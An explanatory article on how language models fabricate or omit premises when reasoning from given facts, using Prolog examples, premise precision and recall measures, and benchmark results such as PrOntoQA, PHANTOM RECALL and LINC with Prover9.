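# Fabrication and Omission When Language Models Reason from Stated Premises

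## Reasoning from stated premises and the two ways it fails

Reasoning from stated premises means working out what follows from a given set of facts and rules without adding anything to them. A clerk does this when applying a refund policy to a customer's case, and a student does it when solving a logic puzzle. Computer programs have done it for decades. Theorem provers search for formal proofs, logic-programming systems such as Prolog answer queries from a list of facts and rules, and constraint solvers look for values that satisfy a list of conditions. All of these are symbolic reasoners, which apply fixed formal rules to premises written in a formal language. Large language models, which learn to generate text from very large collections of it, can take premises in ordinary English, but nothing in their design confines them to those premises.

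Language models fail at reasoning from stated premises in two characteristic ways. Fabrication is using something the premises do not supply, and omission is failing to find or use a premise the answer depends on. Researchers look for both in the trace (also called the chain of thought), which is the steps a model writes before its answer. Traces are longest in reasoning models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write at length before answering.

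The experiments on these failures cover models from GPT-4o and Claude 3, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Stronger models released since then still miss rules. *RuleTrek* (2026) tests whether models can find and apply rules from rule documents in six domains. GPT-6.1-Sol had the best score for identifying the applicable rules, 62.47%, compared with 60.20% for GPT-5.5.

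### Entailment, soundness, completeness

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines an argument as valid if no interpretation (a way of giving meaning to the symbols) makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The premises don't have to be true in fact. For example, "every metal floats on water" and "iron is a metal" entail that iron floats on water. Someone who rejects this inference because iron sinks is judging whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows from the premises.

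A deductive system is sound if it derives only what the premises entail, and complete if it can derive everything they entail. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that derives nothing is sound and one that derives every sentence is complete. Classical first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some", has deductive systems that are both sound and complete.

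Premises rarely settle every question, so a reasoner also needs a convention for the questions they leave open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes a travel agent who searches a database for a direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk, finds none, and tells the client that there is none. The agent assumes a closed world, in which anything the database does not list or imply counts as false. In an open world, the same search would leave it unknown whether a direct flight exists.

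### Why "hallucination" is not quite the word

When a model answers from memory, people call its mistakes hallucinations, usually meaning false statements about the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define them as plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Part of their explanation is statistical: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from that training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This explains errors about facts a model has to remember, but it explains much less when the problem itself states every fact. Kalai and colleagues give one example of such an error. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" across ten trials, although the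 question contained the word, which has one D.

The term "hallucination" used to have a narrower meaning. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and on summarisation, where even a true statement counted if the document did not support it. Much current work calls this intrinsic hallucination, which *HalluLens* (2025) defines as output inconsistent with the input rather than with the training data. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text supplied to the model gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. The reverse happens when a model faithfully repeats a misleading source, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points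 out.

Fabrication fits the older sense of hallucination, but it doesn't match every definition. Liu and colleagues propose a single scheme for all uses of the term. An evaluator chooses a reference world (a document, a database, the facts at large) and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources, then labels each claim true, false or unknown. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. If the stated premises are the reference world, an invented fact is false in a closed world and so counts as a hallucination. In an open world, an invented fact that the premises neither entail nor contradict is unknown, so it doesn't count as a hallucination, but it is still a fabrication, and any conclusion that rests on it is unsupported.

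### A small example

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, illustrate Prolog with a policy about who may use a company's systems. A smaller policy of the same kind has three facts and two rules:

```
trained(alice).                           % F1
confirmed(alice).                         % F2
trained(bob).                             % F3
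may_open(X) :- trained(X), verified(X).   % R1
verified(X) :- confirmed(X).              % R2
```

Alice and Bob have completed security training, and the company has confirmed Alice's identity. The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for anyone. R1 allows people to open the payroll system if they are trained and verified, and R2 counts people as verified if the company has confirmed their identity.

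To determine whether Alice may open payroll, Prolog works backward from the query, a method called backward chaining. It matches the query to the conclusion of R1 and replaces it with two subgoals, that Alice is trained and that she is verified. F1 satisfies the first. Prolog uses R2 to replace the second with the subgoal that her identity is confirmed, which F2 satisfies. No subgoals remain, so the answer is yes. The proof has depth two because the longest path from the facts to the conclusion applies two rules, R2 and then R1.

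The derivation for Bob starts the same way. F3 establishes his training, and R2 again requires a confirmed identity. This time Prolog searches the whole program without finding a match, so the query fails.

A language model that fabricates might write that Bob is trained, that companies check identities when they hire, that Bob's identity is therefore confirmed, and that he may open payroll. This answer is wrong because the premises do not include the claim about hiring, though it is reasonable and may be true of this company. A model that omits might write that Alice is trained, that she also needs a confirmed identity, that the premises mention none, and that nobody can therefore show she may open payroll. This model has missed F2, on the second line, which confirms Alice's identity.

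Prolog makes neither mistake on this program. It can establish a subgoal only by matching it against a listed fact or the conclusion of a listed rule, and it fails a subgoal only after trying every match. (Circular rules can make Prolog run forever, but this program has none.) But this guarantee covers only inference from the program text. If someone translating the policy from English drops F2 or adds a line about Bob, Prolog will derive the wrong answer even though each step is valid.

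### Definitions and measures

Let P be the set of stated premises, N the set of premises needed to prove the conclusion, and U the set of everything the trace uses as given. In the example, P has five members, and N is {F1, F2, R1, R2} for the query about Alice.

- A fabrication is a member of U that is outside P and does not follow from P.
- An omission is a member of N that is missing from U.

Whether a statement follows from P matters because traces skip steps. "Alice is verified" is not on the list, but F2 and R2 entail it, so a model that asserts it has not fabricated anything. Under a strict count, F2 and R2 would still be omitted, and a fair scorer has to decide whether the model used them without writing them down. The same definition applies to a result the model claims to have computed, which is a fabrication if no valid steps from the premises produce it.

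A trace about Alice that also cites F3 contains an unnecessary premise, which is neither fabrication nor omission. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) makes the same distinction for syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments of the "all A are B" kind, and for longer chains built from them. Proofs with unnecessary premises could still be valid, but proofs with missing premises could not, and some failed predictions contained premises the models had made up to make the inference work. *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) had earlier distinguished "wrong selection" of evidence from "hallucination", meaning evidence that the context contradicts or cannot verify. It found wrong selection in 33.26% of the cases where text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and Bard had given faulty explanations, and hallucination in 27.46%. Those models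 are long out of date. The 33.26% is also not a rate of omission, because "wrong selection" includes picking an unsuitable fact as well as ignoring a necessary one.

Two fractions turn the definitions into measures:

- premise precision = (members of U that are in P or follow from P) ÷ (all members of U)
- premise recall = (members of N that are in U) ÷ (all members of N)

Fabrication lowers precision and omission lowers recall.

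| Trace | Premise precision | Premise recall | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, correct derivation | 4/4 | 4/4 | right |
| Bob, with an invented confirmation of identity | 3/4 | undefined | wrong |
| Alice, with F2 overlooked | 3/3 | 3/4 | wrong |
| Alice, with F2 and R2 overlooked and two inventions in their place | 2/4 | 2/4 | right |

Recall is undefined for Bob because no proof exists, so N is empty. In the last row, the model overlooks Alice's confirmed identity and the rule about it, then makes up two premises, that her manager vouched for her and that a manager's word counts as verification. The model fails in both ways but still answers correctly, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone how often either failure occurs.

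Published measures with similar names are calculated differently. In *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* (2022), premise recall is the share of all the original premises, needed or not, that the proof uses. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), which tests models on airline baggage fees, basketball trades and income tax, calculates recall over the relevant rules, as above. Its precision is the share of applied rules that are relevant, but it counts only rules in the rulebook and so leaves out any that a model made up. On the easiest airline problems, without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.616, and answered 2% of the problems correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.000 and 0.702, and answered 4% correctly. Every model in the study had perfect precision on these problems, probably because the parser filled in a template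 of the correct calculation, which left little room for a superfluous rule. On the easiest basketball problems, where the parser checked each answer against the full list of rules, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.650 and a recall of 0.446. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports rule recall and precision, for eleven more recent models, and finds that they often miss relevant rules, misapply those they find, or lose track of how one rule depends on another.

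One conclusion may have several proofs, and then N is not unique. Suppose the policy also lets anyone in the payroll department open payroll, and lists Alice as a member. A trace that cites only those two premises proves the conclusion but has a recall of zero against the N given earlier. The remedy is to list every minimal set of premises that entails the conclusion (minimal in that removing any premise would break the proof), score the trace against each, and keep the best score. An omission then matters only if U contains none of those sets in full. The list can get long, because ten successive steps with two alternatives each give 1,024 proofs. Al-Negheimish and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each predicate in their programs exactly one rule, so each conclusion has at most one proof.

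Researchers have to infer U from text. Al-Negheimish and colleagues had only a summary of GPT-5.5's trace, because OpenAI keeps the full one private, and Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the applied rules from the models' answers. A premise that a model used but never wrote down looks like an omission, so measured recall is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Which wrong answer each failure produces

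In ordinary logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. This property, called monotony, follows from the definition of entailment, because any interpretation that makes a larger set of premises true also makes any smaller set inside it true, along with whatever the smaller set entails. A model that fabricates is in effect reasoning from P plus some extra premises. Everything provable from P remains provable, so an answer can change only from "not provable" to "provable". A model that omits is reasoning from part of P. It gains no conclusions and may lose some, so an answer can change only from "provable" to "not provable". Bob's case and Alice's case each show one of these changes.

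An invented premise has the most drastic effect when it contradicts a stated one. In classical logic any sentence follows from a contradiction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, so every query becomes provable.

In many tests the possible answers are "true", "false" and "unknown", so the model must determine both whether the premises entail a statement and whether they entail its negation. Fabrication can lead the model to answer "true" or "false" when the correct answer is "unknown", and omission can lead to the reverse error.

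A model's answer alone can sometimes show how its reasoning failed. If the model wrongly answers "provable" and writes out a full argument, the argument must contain a fabrication, because valid steps from the premises P cannot reach a conclusion that P does not entail. A wrong "not provable" is more ambiguous, because the model may have overlooked a premise, or it may have noticed them all but stopped before combining them.

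When the question is whether a solution exists, the two failures have the opposite effects. Suppose three employees must fill two shifts, and Bob cannot work with Alice or Carol. A schedule exists, with Alice and Carol on one shift and Bob on the other. If a model invents the condition that Alice and Carol cannot work together, no schedule is left. Each condition can only remove candidates, so inventing one leads to a false "no solution" and overlooking one leads to a false "solution exists", usually along with a schedule that breaks the overlooked condition. Graph-colouring problems, where two points joined by a line cannot have the same colour, have this form. The logic is the same as before, because "no solution" means that the conditions entail a contradiction, and extra premises can only make a contradiction easier to derive.

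With closed-world negation neither direction is fixed. Reading "not provable" as "false" changes nothing so long as the rules themselves contain no negation. But Prolog also allows rules such as this one, which could replace R1:

```
may_open(X) :- trained(X), \+ suspended(X).
```

The sign `\+` succeeds when Prolog tries to prove what comes after it and fails. Bob may now open payroll, since he is trained and nothing in the program implies that he is suspended. If a model fabricates a suspension for him, it will wrongly answer "not provable". If the premises did list a suspension and the model omitted it, the error would be a false "provable". If the premises did not list Bob's training, fabricating it would still produce a false "provable", as fabrication does without negation. The direction of the error depends on how many negations lie between the premise and the conclusion. An odd number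 reverses the direction, and an even number leaves it unchanged. If a premise reaches the conclusion by both kinds of path, fabricating or omitting it can push the answer either way.

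## GPT-4o and Claude models on short problems

In 2024, the best language models still made mistakes on problems with up to about twenty premises and proofs of up to three steps. Such short problems are useful for studying fabrication and omission because researchers can write out the whole proof and compare a model's trace with it. In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) made this comparison for GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. They also instructed the models in strategies that automated theorem provers use. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the scores don't reflect what current models can do.

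### Strategies from theorem proving

The problems come from PrOntoQA, a program that generates new ones on demand, so a model is unlikely to have seen a particular problem in training. McGinness and Baumgartner used its hardest settings, in which the statements contradict common knowledge and many are irrelevant to the question. One problem has 17 statements, including these:

- Each sheep is a feline.
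- Every feline is a snake.
- Each snake is luminous.
- Every dog is not luminous.
- Alex is a sheep.

The question is whether Alex is luminous. He is, and the proof uses every statement above except the one about dogs.

Bottom-up reasoning, or forward chaining, starts from the facts and applies every rule that fits. Alex is a sheep, so he is sunny, a feline and a mammal. As a feline he is aggressive, a snake and a carnivore, and as a snake he is luminous, which answers the question. The method also derives many irrelevant facts.

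Top-down reasoning is the backward chaining that Prolog used on the payroll policy. It starts from "Alex is luminous" and checks whether he is a snake, then whether he is a feline, and then whether he is a sheep, which the problem states he is. The rule about dogs also concerns being luminous, so a reasoner may follow it to a dead end and have to go back.

The magic set transformation works backward from the question to find which rules could matter, discards the rest, and then works forward. In the Alex example, it discards rules such as those about sunny sheep and opaque carnivores, and the forward pass takes three steps.

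A theorem prover runs such a strategy as a program, but the language models received it as English instructions, which they could fail to follow correctly. McGinness and Baumgartner compared these three prompts with three simpler ones: the question alone, a request to reason step by step, and the same request with a worked example. Each model answered about 300 problems per prompt, divided equally among proofs of one, two and three steps.

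They counted unclear answers and refusals to decide as "false". This hides some omissions, because a model that overlooks a premise and doesn't give a clear answer is still marked correct whenever the correct answer is "false", which is about half the time.

### Finding the missing steps

McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Steamroller Problems*, had already defined three error types while testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro.

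| Error type | Sign of it in the response | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Only "true" or "false" | Nothing about how the model reasoned |
| Missing steps | A fact or rule from the proof does not appear | An omission, or a step the model took without writing it |
| Wrong method | The steps are in an order the strategy does not allow | Disobedience to the prompt; the argument may still be valid |

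None of these types covers fabrication. McGinness and Baumgartner adapted the scheme of Xu and colleagues, which has a category for hallucinated evidence, but considered that category less relevant to problems this short. That may have been a mistake, because a model given false statements about animals may use true ones instead. In a preliminary test without irrelevant statements, GPT-3.5 got 99.4% of problems right when the statements were true in reality, 90.2% when they were about fictional things, and 68.6% when they were false. The proofs had the same form in all three cases, so GPT-3.5 was probably relying partly on prior knowledge about animals. GPT-4 was less affected, getting 97.4% of problems right when the statements were false.

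The automatic check for missing steps uses spaCy, a free library for analysing English text, to put each sentence of a response into a standard form and identify what the pronouns refer to. From a response that Sally "is a lepidopteran (statement 5), which means she is not hot", it extracts "Sally is lepidopteran" and "Sally is not hot". A program then checks whether every fact and rule in the correct proof appears in the extracted list. If so, the reasoning counts as complete, and a second check compares the order of the steps with the order the strategy requires.

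This method can mistake unusual phrasing for a missing step. In their follow-up, *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) instead used 118 hand-written text patterns and reviewed 835 responses themselves. The change mattered most for Claude 3 Opus. The *Stalls* paper found that it rarely followed the bottom-up strategy, because it wrote the rules before the facts. The follow-up found that it followed the strategy in 96% of its correct answers. Accuracy and average response length are the same in both papers, so the difference seems to come from the scoring.

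### Correct answers and complete reasoning

The table gives the follow-up's figures for three of the six prompts. "Complete" is the percentage of correct answers whose reasoning contained every step of the proof. Guessing would get about 50% of the answers right.

| Model | Question alone: correct | complete | Bottom up: correct | complete | Top down: correct | complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
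| GPT-4 | 83% | 1% | 95% | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 95% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83% | 77% | 97% | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73% | 60% | 98% | 97% | 93% | 90% |

GPT-4 gave almost no reasoning when it received only the question. It usually wrote a single word, so we cannot tell which premises it used. It was still right 83% of the time, though its accuracy fell from 94% on one-step proofs to 71% on three-step proofs. Claude 3 Opus wrote out its reasoning, but 23% of its correct answers lacked a necessary step. It may have worked through those steps without writing them down, or it may have guessed. With bottom-up instructions, both its accuracy and its completeness rose to 97%, so it could find and write down nearly all the premises it had been leaving out.

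The models followed the top-down strategy less reliably. Among correct answers, 72% of GPT-4o's, 79% of Claude 3 Opus's and 46% of GPT-4's had the steps in the required order. Yet GPT-4 was more accurate with this prompt than with any other, so departing from the strategy did not visibly reduce its accuracy.

The "stall" in the paper's title is the lack of progress between GPT-4 in December 2023 and the other three models in August 2024. The newer models did clearly better only on prompts that gave neither a worked example nor a strategy, which the paper attributes to training or hidden instructions that made them reason step by step unasked. With bottom-up instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 86%, 11 points below the older Claude 3 Opus. Sonnet was accessed through a chat subscription and Opus through an API, which may have affected the comparison. The stall was short, as the reasoning models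 o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close to 100% on most prompts in the follow-up and left out almost no steps.

Complete reasoning did not guarantee a correct answer. In the *Steamroller* study, the correlation between completeness and correctness was below 0.3 for every model, and it was weak to medium for the 2024 models. McGinness and Baumgartner also measured the share of the proof's facts, both stated and derived, that appeared in each response. GPT-4 gave 29 wrong answers with the bottom-up and magic set prompts, and on average these contained 97% to 98% of the facts, so omission can't explain many of those errors. Unless the scoring program misread the final answer, GPT-4 stated nearly all the facts it needed and then took an invalid step. By contrast, when the prompt included a worked example, Gemini Pro's wrong answers contained only 39% of the facts, compared with 75% for its correct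 ones, which is what we would expect if omission caused many of its errors.

The study's precision figures are much weaker evidence of fabrication. GPT-4's correct bottom-up answers had an average precision of only 0.43, but this measure counts only facts in the shortest proof as relevant. A fact outside that proof, such as "Alex is aggressive", lowers precision as much as an invented one would, even though the premises entail it.

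### Questions about a single stated fact

A model may fail to use a stated fact even when it is the only one given. In *LP-LM*, Wu and Liu (2025) built a system that stores English sentences as Prolog terms and answers a question by matching it to a stored sentence. It can retrieve facts but not reason from them. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini a fact followed by a question about it.

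In one prompt, the premise was that the drug furosemide causes temporary hearing loss, and the question was what causes it. The part of GPT-4o's answer that Wu and Liu print lists loud noise, medications and sudden changes in air pressure, among other causes, but not furosemide. Gemini named the drug. In another prompt, the premise was that fir trees can grow in human lungs, and the question was what can grow there. GPT-4o listed infections, tumours and foreign objects, and added that trees generally cannot grow there.

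The prompts did not tell the models to rely on the stated fact, so the answers show what the models did with a premise without that instruction. Judged as attempts to answer from the premise, GPT-4o's answers committed both failures, leaving out the premise and using the model's own knowledge instead. But someone who asks what causes hearing loss may well want a full list, and a model that accepted fir trees in lungs without comment would be a worse assistant.

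The twelve answers also show very little about how often the behaviour occurs. Wu and Liu used two facts, each in two formats, and report only the first run of each model. If a model does something in its only reported run, a 95% confidence interval for how often it does so is 2.5% to 100%. Wu and Liu also chose these examples to illustrate failures. The answers are enough to prove that the behaviour occurs, but not to rank the models or estimate an error rate.

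Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues measured GPT-4o's accuracy in a larger experiment, reported in *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, with a prompt that asked explicitly whether the premises entail a hypothesis. Each problem had up to 50 premises, such as "Alice is noisy or Alice is cheerful". In the easiest group, any hypothesis that followed from the premises was one of them, so the model only had to look for it in the list. GPT-4o answered 91.6% to 93.6% of these correctly across three test sets when it could write only "yes" or "no", and 97.2% to 100% when it explained its reasoning first. On three-step problems it got between 51% and 77% right, with or without an explanation, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

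That is far below GPT-4o's 93% on PrOntoQA, where proofs also had up to three steps. The form of the premises may be part of the reason. "Each sheep is a feline" can be applied directly to a sheep, whereas "Alice is not hesitant or Alice is spiky" has to be read as "if Alice is hesitant, she is spiky" before it can be used. GPT-4o's results are only accuracies, so they do not distinguish overlooked premises from invalid steps.

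The reasoning model o3-mini scored at least 98% on all these problems, and Ariyani and colleagues could explain its few errors. It treated "podgy" as meaning "overweight" and "lively" as contradicting "listless", although every adjective was meant to be independent. Strictly, these are fabrications, because the premises contain no such rules. The researchers blame the problems' wording rather than the model's reasoning, which is fair, because most English speakers would make the same connections.

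### Puzzles the models remember

With a famous puzzle, a model can fall back on something more specific than general knowledge. In one, three ants stand on the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. What is the probability of a collision? The ants avoid each other in only two of the eight equally likely combinations of directions, when all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise, so the answer is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4.

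Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, changed the puzzle so that all three ants pick the clockwise direction. They can no longer meet head-on, so the probability of a collision is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, which is the answer to the original puzzle. One response explicitly interpreted "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction".

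This argument omits the premise that every ant goes clockwise and fabricates a replacement from the original puzzle. The arithmetic that follows is valid, so a check of the individual steps would find no error after the first line. The mistake is partly excusable, since "randomly pick the clockwise direction" is odd English and a reader could take it for a misprint.

The full benchmark has 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions, each with a new answer. Models were almost perfect on the originals. On the altered versions, human graders marked 29.5% of GPT-4o's answers correct and 46.3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The reasoning models did better, with 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 59.7% for o3.

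These scores probably exaggerate the problem, because some of the official answers are debatable. In one altered riddle, a condemned man must choose the safest of three rooms, which contain a "fireplace of raging fires", armed shooters, and lions that have not eaten for three days. The models chose the room with the lions, claiming that the animals would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. This is another remembered premise, since the lions in the usual version have starved for years. But the official answer, that the fire is safe because it is in a fireplace, doesn't clearly follow from the riddle either. In another riddle, a dog crosses a river in the rain without wetting its fur. The official answer is that the dog is bald, and graders had to reject any other explanation, however plausible.

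Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also classified errors step by step, though only for five small open models. Depending on the model, 21% to 23% of faulty premises were unsupported assumptions and 18% to 22% misrepresented the puzzle, both of which are forms of fabrication. Another 24% to 27% were true but did not support the conclusion, which makes the step invalid. GPT-4o labelled the errors, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 71% of the time, so the percentages are rough.

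### Evidence that memory is the cause

A model that scores low on altered puzzles may be remembering the originals, or the altered versions may simply be hard. To rule out the second explanation, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 well-known puzzles as little as possible to make each answer obvious. Every model did worse on the easy versions than on the originals.

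| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The researchers then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic. GPT-4o's score on these rose from 33% to 52%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 55% to 63%. All nine models in this comparison improved. A new setting would not help a model that could not do the reasoning, so the familiar wording must have caused some of the errors.

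Annotators also read the solutions to all 97 easy puzzles, looking for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. They found them in 76 of GPT-4o's solutions and 63 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's in 31 cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 26.

Models can draw on memory for a method as well as a premise. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether all can end up the same colour. Each meeting changes the difference between any two counts by zero or three. For all the chameleons to match, two counts must reach zero, so two of the starting counts must differ by a multiple of three. None do, so the answer is no. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple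 one can meet a yellow one and all become maroon. The reasoning model o1 correctly answered yes, but it did so by repeating the same argument, finding that it no longer ruled out a single colour, and concluding that a single colour was possible. This is invalid, because failing to prove something impossible does not prove it possible. The puzzle contained all the premises o1 needed, and o1 invented none.

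Later models that had almost stopped leaving steps out of short proofs still used remembered premises. Annotators found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's solutions and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, about half as many as in GPT-4o's. At least 20 in each case had wrong answers and nearly copied the original solution. The annotators did not count such solutions for o3, which often gave only its final answer. On the 64 puzzles with rewritten versions, o3 solved 75% with the familiar wording and 80% with the new wording, the smallest gain of the nine models.

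## A theorem prover and a language model on the same problems

A language model that reasons in English has to both interpret the premises and deduce from them, and it can make mistakes in either task. Researchers can separate the two by having the model translate the premises into a formal language and giving the deduction to a solver. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4, and also had GPT-4 answer the same problems with a trace. They examined the errors of both methods closely, and later studies have repeated the comparison with stronger models.

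### From English premises to a verdict

In LINC, the model translates each premise and the conclusion into first-order logic. Prover9, a theorem prover, then returns "true" if it can derive the conclusion, "false" if it can derive its negation, and "uncertain" if it can derive neither. The model translates each problem ten times, and the most common verdict becomes the answer.

Provers such as Prover9 work by refutation. To derive C from a set of formulas T, the prover adds "not C" to T and draws consequences until two of them contradict each other. The contradiction shows that T entails C.

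This pipeline can fail in five places. First, the model may write a formula that the prover cannot read. In LINC, 13% of GPT-4's translations had such an error, as did 24% of GPT-3.5's and 38% of those by StarCoder+, a small open model. The usual cause was using one symbol in two ways, such as "Summer" both for a property of years and as the name of something students love. These errors are at least visible, because the prover returns an error message instead of a verdict, and another attempt may succeed.

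A formula can also be syntactically valid but mean the wrong thing. For "the cow eats the dog", StarCoder+ wrote `Cow(Eats(Dog))` instead of `Eats(Cow, Dog)`. Every model had trouble with "either A or B". GPT-4's formula for "an animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel" allows an animal to be both, though so does the dataset's official formula.

The translation may leave out a premise or part of one, and the prover cannot detect the omission. The prover may also run out of time before it finds a proof.

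The last possible failure is misreading the solver's verdict. In the system that Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, a language model turns the solver's output into the final answer, so it could still misreport a correct verdict. The output can also be ambiguous. When Prolog fails to prove a query, the answer is "false" under a closed-world assumption but may be "unknown" under an open-world one, and a program that applies the wrong convention will give a wrong answer even if the search was correct.

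### Harry and "Walden"

One of GPT-4's translations shows that a small omission can make a translation fail. The problem asks whether Harry is smarter than before, and the correct answer is "true". These are the three premises that matter, with GPT-4's formulas in standard notation (∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and → means "if ... then").

| Premise | Formula |
|---|---|
| People who read a book gain knowledge | ∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Reads(x, y) ∧ Book(y) → Gains(x, Knowledge)) |
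| People who gain knowledge become smarter | ∀x (Gains(x, Knowledge) → Smarter(x)) |
| Harry read the book "Walden" | Reads(Harry, Walden) |

To derive Smarter(Harry), the prover needs Gains(Harry, Knowledge), which in turn requires Person(Harry), Reads(Harry, Walden) and Book(Walden). It has only Reads(Harry, Walden), so its verdict is "uncertain".

That verdict is correct for these formulas, and the error is entirely in the translation. If Walden is a newspaper and Harry learns nothing from it, all three formulas are true and the conclusion is false, so the formulas do not entail it.

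The two facts are missing for different reasons. The English premise calls "Walden" a book, so GPT-4 omitted something the problem states. But no premise states that Harry is a person, and readers infer it from his name and the fact that he reads. Under a strict definition, a translator that adds Person(Harry) fabricates a premise. Yet the prover needs both facts to reach the official answer, so that answer is right only if someone adds Person(Harry).

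### What soundness guarantees

Prover9 is sound, so when it derives a conclusion, the formulas it received entail that conclusion. For the result to hold for the English problem, every formula used in the proof must follow from the English premises, and the formula for the conclusion must mean the same as the English conclusion. A person can check both conditions because the proof lists the formulas it used. Mistakes in other formulas cannot invalidate the proof, because in classical logic a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

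An "uncertain" verdict is much harder to trust. It is right only if the translation preserves everything in the premises that could help settle the question, and if the prover has established that no proof exists rather than stopped searching early. Soundness guarantees neither condition. If translators omit more than they invent, we should expect a prover's "true" and "false" to be reliable and its "uncertain" to be wrong fairly often.

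### GPT-4 with a trace and with a prover

Olausson and colleagues used two datasets. Experts wrote FOLIO's problems in varied English, with 5.3 premises on average. Olausson and colleagues used 182 of these, after removing 22 that contained errors. A program generated ProofWriter's problems, which have short, uniform sentences and 18.8 premises on average. They used 360 of these, with proof depths from zero to five and equal numbers of "true", "false" and "uncertain" answers.

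On ProofWriter, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with the prover, 26 percentage points more than with a trace. Its accuracy with a trace fell as the proofs got longer, while its accuracy with the prover stayed near 100%. On FOLIO, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% with a trace, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.58).

In another condition, the models wrote the formulas and then judged the conclusion themselves. They did no better than when they answered directly, so the gain on ProofWriter came from the prover's deductions, not from writing the problem in logic.

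The two methods score similarly on FOLIO but make different errors. In the table, precision is the share of "true" and "false" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of problems whose correct answer was "true" or "false" that the method got right. Both concern answers, unlike premise precision and premise recall.

| GPT-4 on FOLIO | Answered "true" | "false" | "uncertain" | Precision | Recall |
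|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a trace | 32% | 27% | 41% | 81% | 75% |
| With the prover | 24% | 17% | 57% | 93% | 60% |

The remaining 2% of the prover's results were syntax errors. With a trace, GPT-4 gave a definite answer to about 107 problems and got about 20 wrong. With the prover, it gave about 75 definite answers and got about five wrong. We would expect this pattern from a sound prover and a translator that mostly omits information. Olausson and colleagues also found that the translations often lost information but rarely added false information.

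They list three main types of failure for each method.

| With the prover | With a trace |
|---|---|
| The formulas lack something the English leaves implicit, such as that Harry is a person | The answer does not match the reasoning before it |
| The choice of symbols loses stated information | The model makes an invalid inference |
| The formulas contain syntax errors | The model fails to find a complicated line of reasoning |

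GPT-4, for example, lost information when it turned "Nazi German politician" into the single symbol `NaziGermanPolitician`. The prover could not break the symbol into its parts, so it could not derive that the man was German. GPT-3.5 made a simpler argument unprovable by writing "has four sides" as `FourSides` in one formula and `FourSided` in the next, which a prover treats as unrelated properties.

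In a mismatch between reasoning and answer, the final answer doesn't follow from the reasoning before it. When asked whether platypuses are reptiles, GPT-4 wrote that there was no evidence for this in the premises, then answered "false" instead of "uncertain". In an example of invalid inference, the premises were that students with an F1 visa must apply for a permit to work, and that Mike must apply for one. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, which reverses the rule.

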